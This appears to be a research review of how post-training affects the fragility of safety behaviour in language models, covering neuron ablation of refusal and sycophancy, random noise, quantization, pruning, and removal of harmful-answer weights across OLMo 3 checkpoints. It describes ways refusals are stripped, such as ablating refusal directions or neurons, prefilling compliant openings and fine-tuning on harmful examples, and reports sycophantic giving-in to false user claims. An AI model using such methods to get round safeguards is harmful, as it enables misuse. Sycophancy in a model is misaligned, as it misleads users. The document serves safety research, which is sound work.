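Liu and colleagues applied the method to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B. Removing the top 50 neurons lowered the score for refusal by 64% and for resisting a user's false claims by 80%. It had no effect on the scores for the other six behaviors, which included recalling facts, detecting mathematics and choosing between English and Chinese. They propose that post-training concentrates a behavior in a few neurons when that behavior conflicts with a tendency from pretraining, such as continuing any text or agreeing with whoever wrote it.

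If that is right, post-training makes exactly these behaviors selectively fragile. But two cases are little evidence for a general rule, and the team mentions tool use in Qwen models as an exception, since it also goes against pretraining but depends mostly on attention.

They also compared the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base model, but removed neurons only from the instruct model. The refusal score was about 4 in the base model and 16 in the instruct model. Removing 50 neurons lowered the instruct model's score by 57%. If the requests were comparable, that would leave a score of about 7, and the instruct model would still be more likely to refuse than the intact base model.

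All the weight changes that the team considered large enough to notice were in the attention layers, so the team suggests that post-training sends its signal through existing neurons. But many smaller changes in the MLP layers could also add up. Llama 2 seems to work differently, since it lost almost no safety when Zhou and colleagues replaced its attention weights with the base model's.

### Removing sycophancy also removes correction

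In the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues looked for neurons involved in sycophancy. The model answered a factual question correctly, and then the user objected and suggested a wrong answer. The intact model gave in on 11 of 30 questions, but with 20 neurons removed it gave in on none.

But the same neurons help the model correct users. On 200 questions that contained a false claim, removing ten of them lowered the correction rate from 52% to zero, and doubling their output raised it to 88%. Liu and colleagues think these neurons make the model doubt whatever it has just read. This doubt is useful when the user has made a mistake but harmful when the model's own answer was right, so removing the neurons would seem to increase sycophancy if a test covered only the first situation and reduce it if the test covered only the second.

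The fall to zero may partly reflect another change of wording. When asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the damaged model began with "Yes, that is correct" instead of "No", but then correctly said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France.

With 50 neurons removed, Qwen3-4B still gave in on 17% of questions, down from 60%. The team takes this as a sign that the behavior is more distributed in larger models, but they compared only two models.

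### Can one number predict fragility?

The fall in the refusal score after removing 50 neurons varied widely between models. It was 61% for Qwen3-4B in the comparison across models, 39% for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and zero for Gemma-2-9B and a Gemma 4 model. Liu and colleagues propose a ratio that predicts this fall without removing anything:

ratio = |d · m| / |d · h|.

Here d is the direction in the residual stream that raises the refusal score, m is the output of the last layer's MLP, and h is the residual stream that enters that layer. A higher ratio means that the model computes more of its decision to refuse in the last layer and less in earlier layers.

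The team reports that the ratio explains 81% of the variance in fragility across 13 models. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, the security company where all three authors work, presents it as a candidate "safety fragility score" for comparing models before deployment. The paper lists both numbers for six of the models:

| Model | Ratio | Fall in refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.06 | 57% |
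| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.34 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 58% |

Among these six, the ratio explains only about 11% of the variance. Qwen2.5-14B has the lowest ratio but one of the largest falls. The much better fit across all 13 models may depend on a few extreme cases, such as the Gemma models with no fall. The fit also depends on the formula, since a version of the ratio that counted only the MLP's own contribution explained 52%.

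Even a perfect prediction would be of limited use, because it would predict only a change in the first token. Qwen3-4B had one of the largest falls but gave almost no harmful answers to the 520 requests. A fall of zero also doesn't make Gemma-2-9B robust, since Joad and colleagues stopped 81% of its refusals by removing a single direction. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their standard rating selects some wrong neurons in models that, like Gemma, apply an extra normalization step after each MLP.

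### Zeroing a neuron can do more than remove it

Most of these experiments set a weight or neuron to zero and treat the result as the effect of its absence. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues argue that zeroing often changes the signal by a different amount than researchers intend. In their true-or-false task, the statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, and one or two neurons in each model carried 53 to 57% of the verdict. Setting the activation of such a neuron to v gives a dose of

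λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the average of its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 again means an intact signal, and −1 a full reversal.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, m = 2 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, while replacing its activation with the one from the false statement gives only λ = −1. For the false statement, Δ = 2 and zeroing gives λ = +2, which strengthens the signal. If post-training raised the two activations to 6 and 4, the neuron would distinguish the statements as well as before, but zeroing it on the true statement would give λ = −5. Zeroing the same neuron may therefore be a very different intervention in a base model than in its chat model.

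Ahmad and colleagues also use the dose to explain apparent self-repair. In their account, some neurons already push against the verdict in the intact model, and they push less as the main signal weakens. The most striking of these neurons in Qwen2.5-7B contributed −5.7 logits to the verdict. As the team weakened and then reversed the main signal, this opposition shrank and turned into support, reaching +8.7 logits at the strongest reversal. Someone who compared only the intact and damaged models would think that a backup had switched on.

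Each neuron's contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose, whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing until the damage reaches some threshold. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses between them with a typical error of 9% of each neuron's range. The relationship is linear only up to a full reversal of the signal, and the response levels off beyond that.

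The same neurons oppose the verdict in the base versions of these models and respond to the dose in the same way. Post-training mostly changed how strong the verdict is relative to these neurons. At the strongest reversal, the opposing neuron in Qwen2.5-7B contributed +7.2 in the base model, compared with +8.7 in the instruct model. But the verdict was about three times as strong in the instruct model, so the opposing neurons restored a smaller share of what was lost, 9 to 10% compared with 22 to 27% in the base model.

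On this task, post-training strengthened the behavior more than it strengthened the neurons that partly compensate when other parts supporting it are removed. If it does the same to refusal, a chat model would lose a larger share of its refusals than weak self-repair in a base model would suggest, though it would start from a much higher refusal rate. Nobody has yet measured this kind of compensation for refusal.

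## Random noise, quantization and general pruning

The studies of heads, neurons and weights removed parts that researchers had picked for their role in a behavior. Damage can also be untargeted, such as adding random noise, rounding the weights to save memory, or pruning a model so that it takes less compute to run. Mild random noise leaves refusal rates roughly unchanged on average, although the rate in a single copy of a model can shift by several percentage points in either direction. Stronger damage weakens refusal but also reduces general ability, and the scoring method often determines which appears to decline more.

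### Why untargeted damage is a separate test

A behavior can depend on a few parts that are easy to find but that random damage rarely hits. In Qwen3-4B, for example, 50 of the 350,208 neurons control the wording of refusals. Removing 1% of the model's neurons at random would eliminate about 3,500, but on average only 0.5 of those 50. About 60% of the time, it would remove none of them.

Random noise changes every weight, but typically only about 1/√n of its length lies along any given direction in n dimensions. For a model with 8 billion weights, √n is about 89,000, so random noise would have to be about 89,000 times as long as a targeted change to move the model equally far in that direction. *AsFT* (2025) reports that safety depends on the direction of the change. A chat model stayed safe over a wide range along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but became unsafe after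 much smaller changes in harmful directions at right angles to that line.

Robustness to noise is therefore useful to someone who wants to compress a model, but it is weak evidence of how well refusal would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

### How refusal falls as noise grows

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. For each layer i with weights θ(i), they drew a random vector d(i) and computed

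θ′(i) = θ(i) + α ‖θ(i)‖ d(i) / ‖d(i)‖,

so α = 0.1 changes a layer's weights by 10% of their length. Close to the original weights, the models refused harmful requests as reliably as before. Farther away, refusal collapsed almost like a step. The team calls the safe region a "safety basin". *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still uses this measure and also describes sharp edges.

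General ability changed more gradually. In Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy on three multiple-choice subjects did not drop as sharply, and accuracy in algebra was highest at α = 0.2. With α = −0.25, the model correctly calculated that a startup had spent $12,000 but began to give guidelines for creating computer viruses. With α = +0.25 in the same direction, it refused the request about viruses but called the arithmetic question unclear. Either refusal or ability can therefore fail first, even in the same model with the same size of noise.

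The scoring may exaggerate the contrast. Multiple-choice accuracy has a floor at about 25%, and phrase matching would count the model's gibberish at α = ±0.5 as compliance. But a basin also appeared when a safety classifier did the scoring, and the model was still good at predicting text up to about |α| = 0.4, so gibberish doesn't explain the whole collapse.

A sharp edge could also explain a result from a 2026 preprint by Badkur and Dak, who added Gaussian noise to each weight tensor of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At σ = 0.2, the model kept 82.2% of its instruction-following score but only 45.1% of its GSM8K score. Refusal varied far more between random seeds than these abilities did, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 67.6%, compared with less than 13%.

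Suppose three noisy copies stay inside the basin and refuse 90% of harmful requests, while two fall outside and refuse 10%. The mean is 58% and the standard deviation is 39 points, so the coefficient of variation is 68%. The coefficient also rises when the mean falls. A standard deviation of 10 points is 11% of a mean of 90 but 50% of a mean of 20. The figure therefore shows that one noisy copy's refusal rate is a poor predictor of another's, but not that refusal declined more than mathematics did.

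Badkur and Dak also found that the measured loss depends on how the model has to answer, as Song and colleagues did when they removed layers. With strong noise in one attention layer, the model kept 47.4% of its MMLU score when it was scored on the probabilities it gave the answer options, but only 4.4% when it had to write an answer.

### Three kinds of damage to Llama-3-8B

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested quantization and noise on the same model. (They are not the team behind *Perturbation Probing*.) Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits, so a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The team quantized either the weights alone or both weights and activations. They also added Gaussian noise to all the weights, or to the activations in proportion to their standard deviation.

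The table shows average accuracy on 11 general tasks and harmful compliance according to two classifiers. The scale of σ evidently differs from the one Badkur and Dak used.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General accuracy | Compliance, HarmBench classifier | Compliance, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
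| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Activation noise, 5% | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

Compliance rose under every kind of damage, and Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment is fragile. An earlier paper they cite, *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025), has a similar finding for activation noise. The evidence is mixed on whether damage reduces safety more than accuracy. With 4-bit weights, the model kept 96% of its accuracy and 88% or 89% of its harmless responses, depending on the classifier, so safety suffered more. Under the weaker weight noise, it kept about 96% of both. Under the strongest activation noise, it kept 76% of its accuracy, and its harmless responses fell to 86% of their original level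 according to one classifier and 41% according to the other.

The classifiers' results differ most when the model is badly damaged. Quantizing both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct practically destroyed it, raising its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 7.6 to 3,232. Its measured compliance was then 0% with the HarmBench classifier, 72% with Llama Guard and 100% with a search for refusal phrases. The model's safety held up fairly well under milder damage. Its compliance rate on the HarmBench classifier fell from 29.7% to 27.7% with 4-bit weights, and to 24.9% with weight noise at σ = 2, which also lowered general accuracy from 68.4% to 59.6%.

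### Training with gradient-free updates

Liu and colleagues propose to make safety sturdier by training on noisy copies of the model. Let f(θ) be the loss on safety examples and v a random Gaussian vector. They define the harm that noise of scale ρ does as

gap(θ) = E[f(θ + ρv)] − f(θ).

Ordinary training follows the gradient of f. A gradient-free update instead compares the loss of two noisy copies and moves the weights toward the better one, using the estimate

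g = v · [f(θ + ρv) − f(θ − ρv)] / 2ρ.

The average of this over v is the gradient of the smoothed loss E[f(θ + ρv)]. If ordinary training has converged, the gradient of f is zero, so a small step of size η changes f only in proportion to η². But the smoothed loss may still have a nonzero gradient. If it does, the step lowers the smoothed loss in proportion to η, and the gap shrinks. The team proves that one sufficiently small step reduces the expected gap under these conditions.

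The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. If the loss were exactly quadratic near the trained weights, smoothing would only add a constant to it, and the update would bring no benefit. The method therefore depends on finding nearby weights where the loss is less sharply curved. It is also unclear whether the experiment's 100 steps of ordinary training come close to convergence.

Most of the improvement came from those 100 steps of ordinary safety training, which lowered compliance with harmful requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, from 10.7% to 6.7% in the intact Llama model and from 21.0% to 9.0% in the version with 4-bit weights. Ten gradient-free steps then lowered the 4-bit figure to 6.7%, with almost no change in general accuracy and about 13% more training time. Averaged over three ways of scoring, they worked better than ten more ordinary steps. But they made no difference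 under weight noise at σ = 2, even though the theorem describes random weight noise. Updating only the four layers most sensitive to damage lowered compliance under that noise from 12.0% to 10.7%, but the 4-bit model then no longer improved by the HarmBench classifier.

These gains are small. The rates move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which suggests that 300 requests were tested, so the drop from 9.0% to 6.7% would be about seven responses. The team also tried updating layers chosen by two standard pruning scores. The resulting 4-bit models predicted text almost equally well, but their compliance rates were 11.3% and 13.7%. Some of the apparent gain may therefore depend on how each model's weights happened to round.

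### Whether rounding acts like random noise

Quantization might threaten post-training in particular, because post-training often changes weights only slightly. With a rounding step of 0.01, a weight of 0.112 in the base model and 0.114 in the chat model both become 0.11. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites evidence that quantized models can lose safety training while still predicting text well, and that they can recover up to 83% of information that they had been trained to forget. (PTQ, or post-training quantization, means rounding a model after all of its training.)

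Rounding doesn't systematically erase small differences between weights. If weights are spread evenly and rounded to the nearest 0.01, one in five pairs that differ by 0.002 will round to values 0.01 apart, and the rest will round to the same value. The average difference is still 0.002, but each weight now has a rounding error.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether the pattern of these errors matters or only their size. It compared real 4-bit versions of chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to versions with equally large errors of other kinds. Some had the original errors shuffled, some had Gaussian noise, and one had every error reversed.

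Real rounding changed two of the three models, in opposite directions. Given a response that already began compliantly, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

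The six random errors had little effect on average (+0.4 points in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama), though individual ones shifted Llama's rate by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse both shifts, and doubling them increased the shifts to +10.7 and −17.8 points. The direction of each shift therefore came mainly from the particular pattern of rounding errors. The small average effect of random errors also fits the safety basin. Rounding changed a typical weight matrix by about 9% of its length, much less than the 25% at which Llama 2 started to explain viruses.

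Loss of general ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Of the three models, Llama lost the least ability to predict text, yet its refusals changed the most. Kaya didn't run a benchmark of knowledge or reasoning, so text prediction is the only measure of ability in this comparison.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports larger losses in a comparison of 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while a text-quality score stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B made with the GPTQ method. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed refusal by less than 3 points in all six models, according to an automated judge.

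The extreme cases need some caution. The quality score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama rose by 8.5 points, which is odd for a compressed model, so something besides rounding, such as the prompt format, may have changed too. The two studies also got different results for Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ, another 4-bit method. Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant shift with a different build and different prompts. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ models, the refusal direction still had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, so a nearly unchanged direction doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

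### Pruning 30% of the channels

Pruning for efficiency removes the parts of a model that seem to matter least for its output. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, used a method that estimates which input channels of a weight matrix matter most for each batch of prompts and skips the rest. They pruned 30% of the channels in two kinds of matrix and did not prune the first six or last three layers, so they removed less than 30% of the whole model.

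Llama-2-7B-chat refused 38% of a collection of jailbreak-style prompts after this pruning and 32% after random pruning. The team then protected the channels most active on harmful prompts whenever the model's activations resembled those from harmful prompts. This raised the refusal rate to 57%. The relative gains over ordinary pruning were 37% in Qwen2.5-14B and 13% in Gemma-3-12B.

Protection didn't fully restore the original behavior. The paper gives no refusal rates for the unpruned models, but it compares each pruned model's decisions with the original's. Llama's decisions matched in 62% of cases after ordinary pruning and 74% with protection, while Qwen's matched in 82% and 86%. Since each decision is just whether to refuse, 62% may not be much better than chance. The team didn't test general ability, so the experiment can't show whether refusal suffered more than other behavior.

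Targeted removal still reduces refusals much more than random pruning. Wei and colleagues eliminated nearly all refusals in the same Llama model by removing less than 3% of its weights, while the model still refused about a third of the prompts after random pruning of 30% of these channels. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the pruned parts differ.

### What the missing base models leave open

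None of these studies added noise to, quantized or pruned a base model. Liu and colleagues use "base models" to mean the chat models they started from. Peng and colleagues came closest, by moving the weights in a straight line from the Llama-2-7B base model to its chat version. Refusal was much higher at the chat end and stayed high for some distance around it. The base model appeared to refuse some requests only because it repeated the system prompt, which contained words on the list of refusal phrases, so it had almost no real refusal that noise could remove.

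These results also can't show whether post-training made the whole network more sensitive to damage. Testing that would require adding the same noise to a base model and its chat model, over many random seeds.

For refusal, the most relevant comparison is between the Llama model before and after the 100 extra steps of safety training. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits raised compliance by 10.3 points before the extra training and 2.3 points after it. Adding 10% activation noise raised compliance by 15.0 points before and 14.4 after. The extra training may have made refusal more robust to rounding but not to activation noise. However, Kaya's results show that a model's refusals can shift by this much depending on the particular rounding errors, so comparing one quantized copy from each stage isn't enough to establish the difference.

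## How harmful-response weights change from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Researchers can remove the weights that produce harmful answers instead of those that produce refusals. This avoids the floor problem, because a base model has little refusal to lose but can already write harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares several base models with their instruct versions and follows OLMo-3-7B through six training checkpoints. In OLMo, harmful answers became easier to remove without other damage as training went on. From preference optimization onward, this was true even with refusal disabled. The experiment doesn't establish that safety training was the cause.

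### A score that keeps its sign

Wei and colleagues, who removed refusals from Llama 2, scored each weight by the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the loss. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign. A weight's score is the average, over many harmful requests and responses, of

w · ∂L/∂w, with L = −log p(harmful response | request).

Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w · ∂L/∂w, which is the negative of the weight's score. Suppose w is 0.5. If the gradient is −0.02, the score is −0.01, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.01, which makes the harmful response less likely. If the gradient is +0.02, removing the weight makes the harmful response more likely. Both weights have the same absolute score, so the team uses the sign and removes only weights with strongly negative scores.

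Like Wei and colleagues, the team kept any weight that also ranked near the top for ordinary instructions, based on the absolute value of its score. Each chat model generated the harmful responses with its refusals disabled. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team gave them the opening words of the chat model's answer and let them continue. The base and chat scores were therefore computed from somewhat different texts.

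Orgad and colleagues claim that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient. Their experiment only removes weights, and writing a convincing scam also requires grammar and knowledge from the rest of the network. Other weights also contribute, since harmful answers declined, though by less, when the team spared the top-ranked weights and removed the next-ranked ones.

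### What the removal does to a chat model

The researchers measured harm with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores a response from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail, so gibberish scores low. They removed about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. They first tested prefilling, in which they began the model's answer with a compliant opening. Removing the weights lowered the score under prefilling from 0.55 to 0.04 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.17 to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

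A harder test combined prefilling with the removal of the weights behind refusal. On requests from a different dataset than the one used to choose the harmful-response weights, removing those weights lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still scored 0.46 after the removal, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 0.13. These reductions are substantial, but Llama and the larger Qwen model kept much of their ability to give harmful answers.

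Removing random weights of the same sizes from the same matrices changed neither harmful answers nor general ability. That is a weak control, since hardly any single weight in a large model matters much. Removing the next-ranked weights is a better control. With refusal disabled, this reduced harmful answers in both Qwen models much less than removing the top-ranked weights did. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) also reports large reductions in unsafe answers with little loss of general ability. It uses a score that needs no gradients, so the finding probably doesn't depend on one scoring formula.

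The team also targeted the weights that matter for answering trivia questions, to check whether the method can isolate any ability it is applied to. This reduced both factual accuracy and harmful answers. The result suggests that harmful answers are unusually separable, but the comparison is uneven because a useful answer about poisons requires facts, so damage to factual recall should lower the harm score anyway. Targeting another narrow kind of writing, such as legal advice, would have been more informative.

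Removing the weights that the team identified from one type of harm also reduced other types. For example, removing the weights for writing malware reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had excluded requests that combined the categories. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped much more with each other than with the set for trivia.

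These categories may share something other than harmfulness, because chat models learn to refuse all of them. The side effects of the removal support this. Llama refused 70% of *harmless* questions about personal finance, up from 2%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered 93% of them but apologized first in 73% of cases. The rate at which Qwen declined to explain why a request was harmful rose from 1% to 99%. It could still give explanations when supplied with a suitable opening, but their quality fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 5.

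Other abilities suffered less. Llama's accuracy fell from 68% to 64% on trivia and from 63% to 58% on a set of standard benchmarks, and its instruction following got somewhat worse. But when given a suitable opening, Llama labeled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, so its judgment about harm was partly impaired.

### Reading a curve of harm against utility

How much harm the team can remove depends on how many weights it prunes. To compare training stages, it tried many combinations of the two cutoffs in each model and plotted the harm score on the horizontal axis and trivia accuracy, its measure of utility, on the vertical. The intact model is at the right of the plot. Stronger pruning moves the points left, which means less harm, and usually down, which means lower accuracy.

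If harmful answers are separable, the curve first runs nearly level to the left, toward the upper-left corner, and drops only later. If they depend on the same weights as everything else, the curve is closer to a straight line down and to the left, because each reduction in harm lowers utility by a similar amount.

A single number can summarize the curve. For an allowed utility loss b, it is the largest value of

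(H₀ − H) / H₀, among all prunings with U₀ − U ≤ b,

where H₀ and U₀ are the intact model's harm score and trivia accuracy, and H and U are the values after pruning. For example, the Llama base model starts with a harm score of 0.66. With a loss of at most 5 points of accuracy, the best pruning lowers it by 47.5%, to about 0.35. The instruct model starts at 0.58 and falls by 92.2%, to about 0.05.

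Picking the best result from many prunings exaggerates the reduction somewhat, especially with only 100 test requests. The test requests also come from the same dataset as the requests used to find the weights, which may be why the percentages below are better than the results on new requests.

### Base models against instruct models

The table shows the largest reductions under prefilling and how often a keyword search found refusals or warnings in responses, before pruning and after the best pruning within 5 points.

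| Model | Intact harm score | Harm reduction, ≤5 points lost | Harm reduction, ≤10 points lost | Refusals or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 0.66 | 47.5% | 57.2% | 19% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.58 | 92.2% | 94.9% | 35% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5-14B base | 0.59 | 93.5% | 97.2% | 48% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.17 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 87% → 99% |
| Mistral-7B base | 0.55 | 18.3% | 18.3% | 23% → 13% |
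| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 65.5% | 90.4% | 40% → 83% |

The Llama and Mistral pairs support the idea that post-training makes harmful answers more separable, but the Qwen pair doesn't. Harmful answers are nearly as separable in Qwen's base model as in its instruct model, and slightly more separable with the larger allowance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair shows the same pattern. Orgad and colleagues' claim that aligned versions do substantially better in all families is therefore too strong.

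Their explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data already included examples of aligned behavior. This fits the base model's high rate of refusals and warnings, but it would make Qwen a poor test of what post-training adds.

Under prefilling, too, pruning may reduce harm either by damaging the model's ability to write a harmful answer or just by making the model return to refusing after the compliant opening. The rise in refusals suggests that the second often happens. Across models and utility budgets, harm tended to fall more where refusals rose more (a correlation of 0.66).

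To tell these causes apart, the team disabled refusal in the instruct models and repeated the measurement. With a utility loss of at most 5 points, the reduction was still 82.3% in Llama and 95.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, but in Mistral it fell from 65.5% to 12.2%. The team did not run this test on any base model, so the Qwen base model's 93.5% reduction could come mostly from increased refusal.

Mistral-7B-Instruct's developers trained it to follow instructions without explicit safety training. It evidently still learned some refusals, which pruning made more apparent. Apart from these refusals, pruning removed harmful answers only by removing much else as well. Instruction training therefore doesn't automatically produce the separability seen in Llama and Qwen, although these models also differ in their data and developers.

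### Six checkpoints of OLMo 3

OLMo 3's intermediate checkpoints are public, so researchers can compare stages of a single training run. The first checkpoint comes from pretraining. The model then goes through mid-training on selected data, training on long texts, SFT, DPO and RL.

| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Refusals or warnings | Harm reduction, ≤5 points lost | Refusal disabled: ≤5 points lost | Refusal disabled: ≤10 points lost |
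|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 33% → 8% | 37.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Mid-training | 45% → 13% | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Long texts | 50% → 58% | 70.4% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT | 46% → 96% | 82.4% | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 79% → 99% | 98.0% | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| RL | 87% → 99% | 99.1% | 72.8% | 95.6% |

Under prefilling alone, separability improved gradually, and the first large step came before post-training, at the long-text checkpoint. Pruning made refusals and warnings less common at the first two checkpoints, but more common from the long-text checkpoint onward.

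With refusal disabled, the main change comes between SFT and DPO. If a loss of 10 points of accuracy was allowed, Orgad and colleagues could remove enough weights to cut the harm score by 38.5% after SFT and 94.1% after DPO. RL made no clear difference. They propose that post-training first teaches the model to refuse, while its ability to produce harmful responses still depends on widely shared weights, and that further training then concentrates this ability in weights that can be removed without much other damage.

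The size of the second step depends heavily on the allowance. OLMo's trivia accuracy is only about 44%, so 10 points is almost a quarter of it. An earlier version of the paper allowed each model to lose 10% of its own accuracy, which is about 4.4 points after DPO. Under that limit, the reduction with refusal disabled was 29% after SFT, 37% after DPO and 29% after RL, so the stages differed little. With a 20% allowance, the reductions were 40%, 94% and 96%. If both versions measured accuracy in the same way, a difference of less than one point in the allowed loss separates a weak result from a strong one. The DPO model's harmful answers are separable, but removing them reduces accuracy more than the paper's phrase "surgical removal" suggests.

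### Safety training or just more training

In a February lab talk, Orgad (2026) called the question of what causes separability "the most shaky part" of the project. Each OLMo checkpoint has had more training of every kind than the one before it. Mid-training already included some alignment data, and the long-text phase reused a subset of it, but a clear improvement followed only the long-text phase, so including such data in training doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

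Separability stayed roughly the same during the RL stage, which did not train the model further to refuse. This is some evidence that not all additional training increases separability, but the DPO model had already reached 94% with the 10-point allowance, which left little room for improvement. Post-training alone can't guarantee separability, because model size matters too. In the Qwen2.5 instruct models, harmful answers were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant tradeoff at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

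The content of OLMo's DPO data makes the cause harder to identify. Much of the training contrasts strong responses with weak ones, whatever the topic, whereas Orgad and colleagues describe DPO as training a model to prefer aligned over misaligned responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of the pairs in OLMo 3's DPO stage simply treat a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's response as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter version's. Another 125,000 pairs rely on a GPT model's judgment.

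Some of the data concerns safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the composition of the OLMo 3 data, lists 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 DPO pairs from CoCoNot, a dataset about requests that a model shouldn't simply comply with. SFT used about five times as many CoCoNot examples as DPO, but the main increase in separability came after SFT. If safety data caused the increase, the contrast between the better and worse response in each DPO pair probably mattered more than the number of examples.

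DPO can also change behavior that its data doesn't obviously target. In OLMo-3-7B, the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and training on the strong-against-weak pairs raised it more than training on the GPT-judged pairs. Separability could be a similar side effect of DPO.

A controlled experiment could continue one SFT checkpoint in three ways: DPO with safety pairs, DPO without them, and an equal amount of further SFT. Orgad and colleagues agree that the question needs a more controlled study. Until someone runs one, the evidence indicates when separability appeared in OLMo, but not why.

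### Harmful answers and refusals both become easier to remove

With refusal disabled but no other weights removed, the SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints had harm scores of 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62. DPO and RL therefore left the model about as able to give harmful answers as it was after SFT, but changed how cleanly researchers could remove that ability.

How safe a model appears is a poor guide to whether pruning can separate its harmful answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the OLMo 3 checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after SFT and 3.9% after RL. On AILuminate, it was 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the rate on both. The SFT checkpoint gave the fewest unsafe answers, but it was the only checkpoint whose harmful answers the pruning could not separate once refusal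 was gone.

Refusal seems to become more fragile in the training stages after SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared successive OLMo checkpoints on 60 harmful requests. All the post-trained checkpoints refused nearly all of the requests while intact. Removing the refusal direction eliminated far fewer refusals at the SFT checkpoint than after DPO or RL, even though the direction hardly changed between stages. Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between two separately post-trained Llama models. The OLMo checkpoints come from a single training sequence, so they are better evidence that something after SFT makes refusal easier to remove, but the study covers only one model family and a small set of requests.

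Refusal is also easier to locate than the ability to give harmful answers, which depends on a small number of weights scattered through much of the network. Orgad and colleagues took the full set of weights for each behavior and tested whether removing only those in one continuous block of layers had the same effect as removing them all. For refusal, a block of five to seven layers (11 to 16% of the depth) was enough in all three of their main models. For harmful answers, the block had to cover half the layers in Llama, and no block covering half the layers was enough in either Qwen model.

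Fragility can therefore help or harm safety. A developer would want a model's ability to give harmful answers to be fragile, because they might then be able to remove it before release, but would want refusal to be robust. In OLMo, the stages after SFT seem to have made both easier to remove, and prefilling can get around refusal without changing any weights.

Removing the harmful-answer weights is not a lasting safeguard either. Pruned models recovered part of the lost ability after fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples, as expected if the underlying knowledge was still there. A language model scored how useful the responses would be to a malicious user. With fine-tuning and prefilling combined, unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10, while pruned models received more low scores, often for text that had the format of a harmful answer but little usable content. StrongREJECT showed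 a smaller difference. In the talk, Orgad said that combining fine-tuning and prefilling restored harmful answers almost entirely by the classifier's measure, and that better fine-tuning might restore more.

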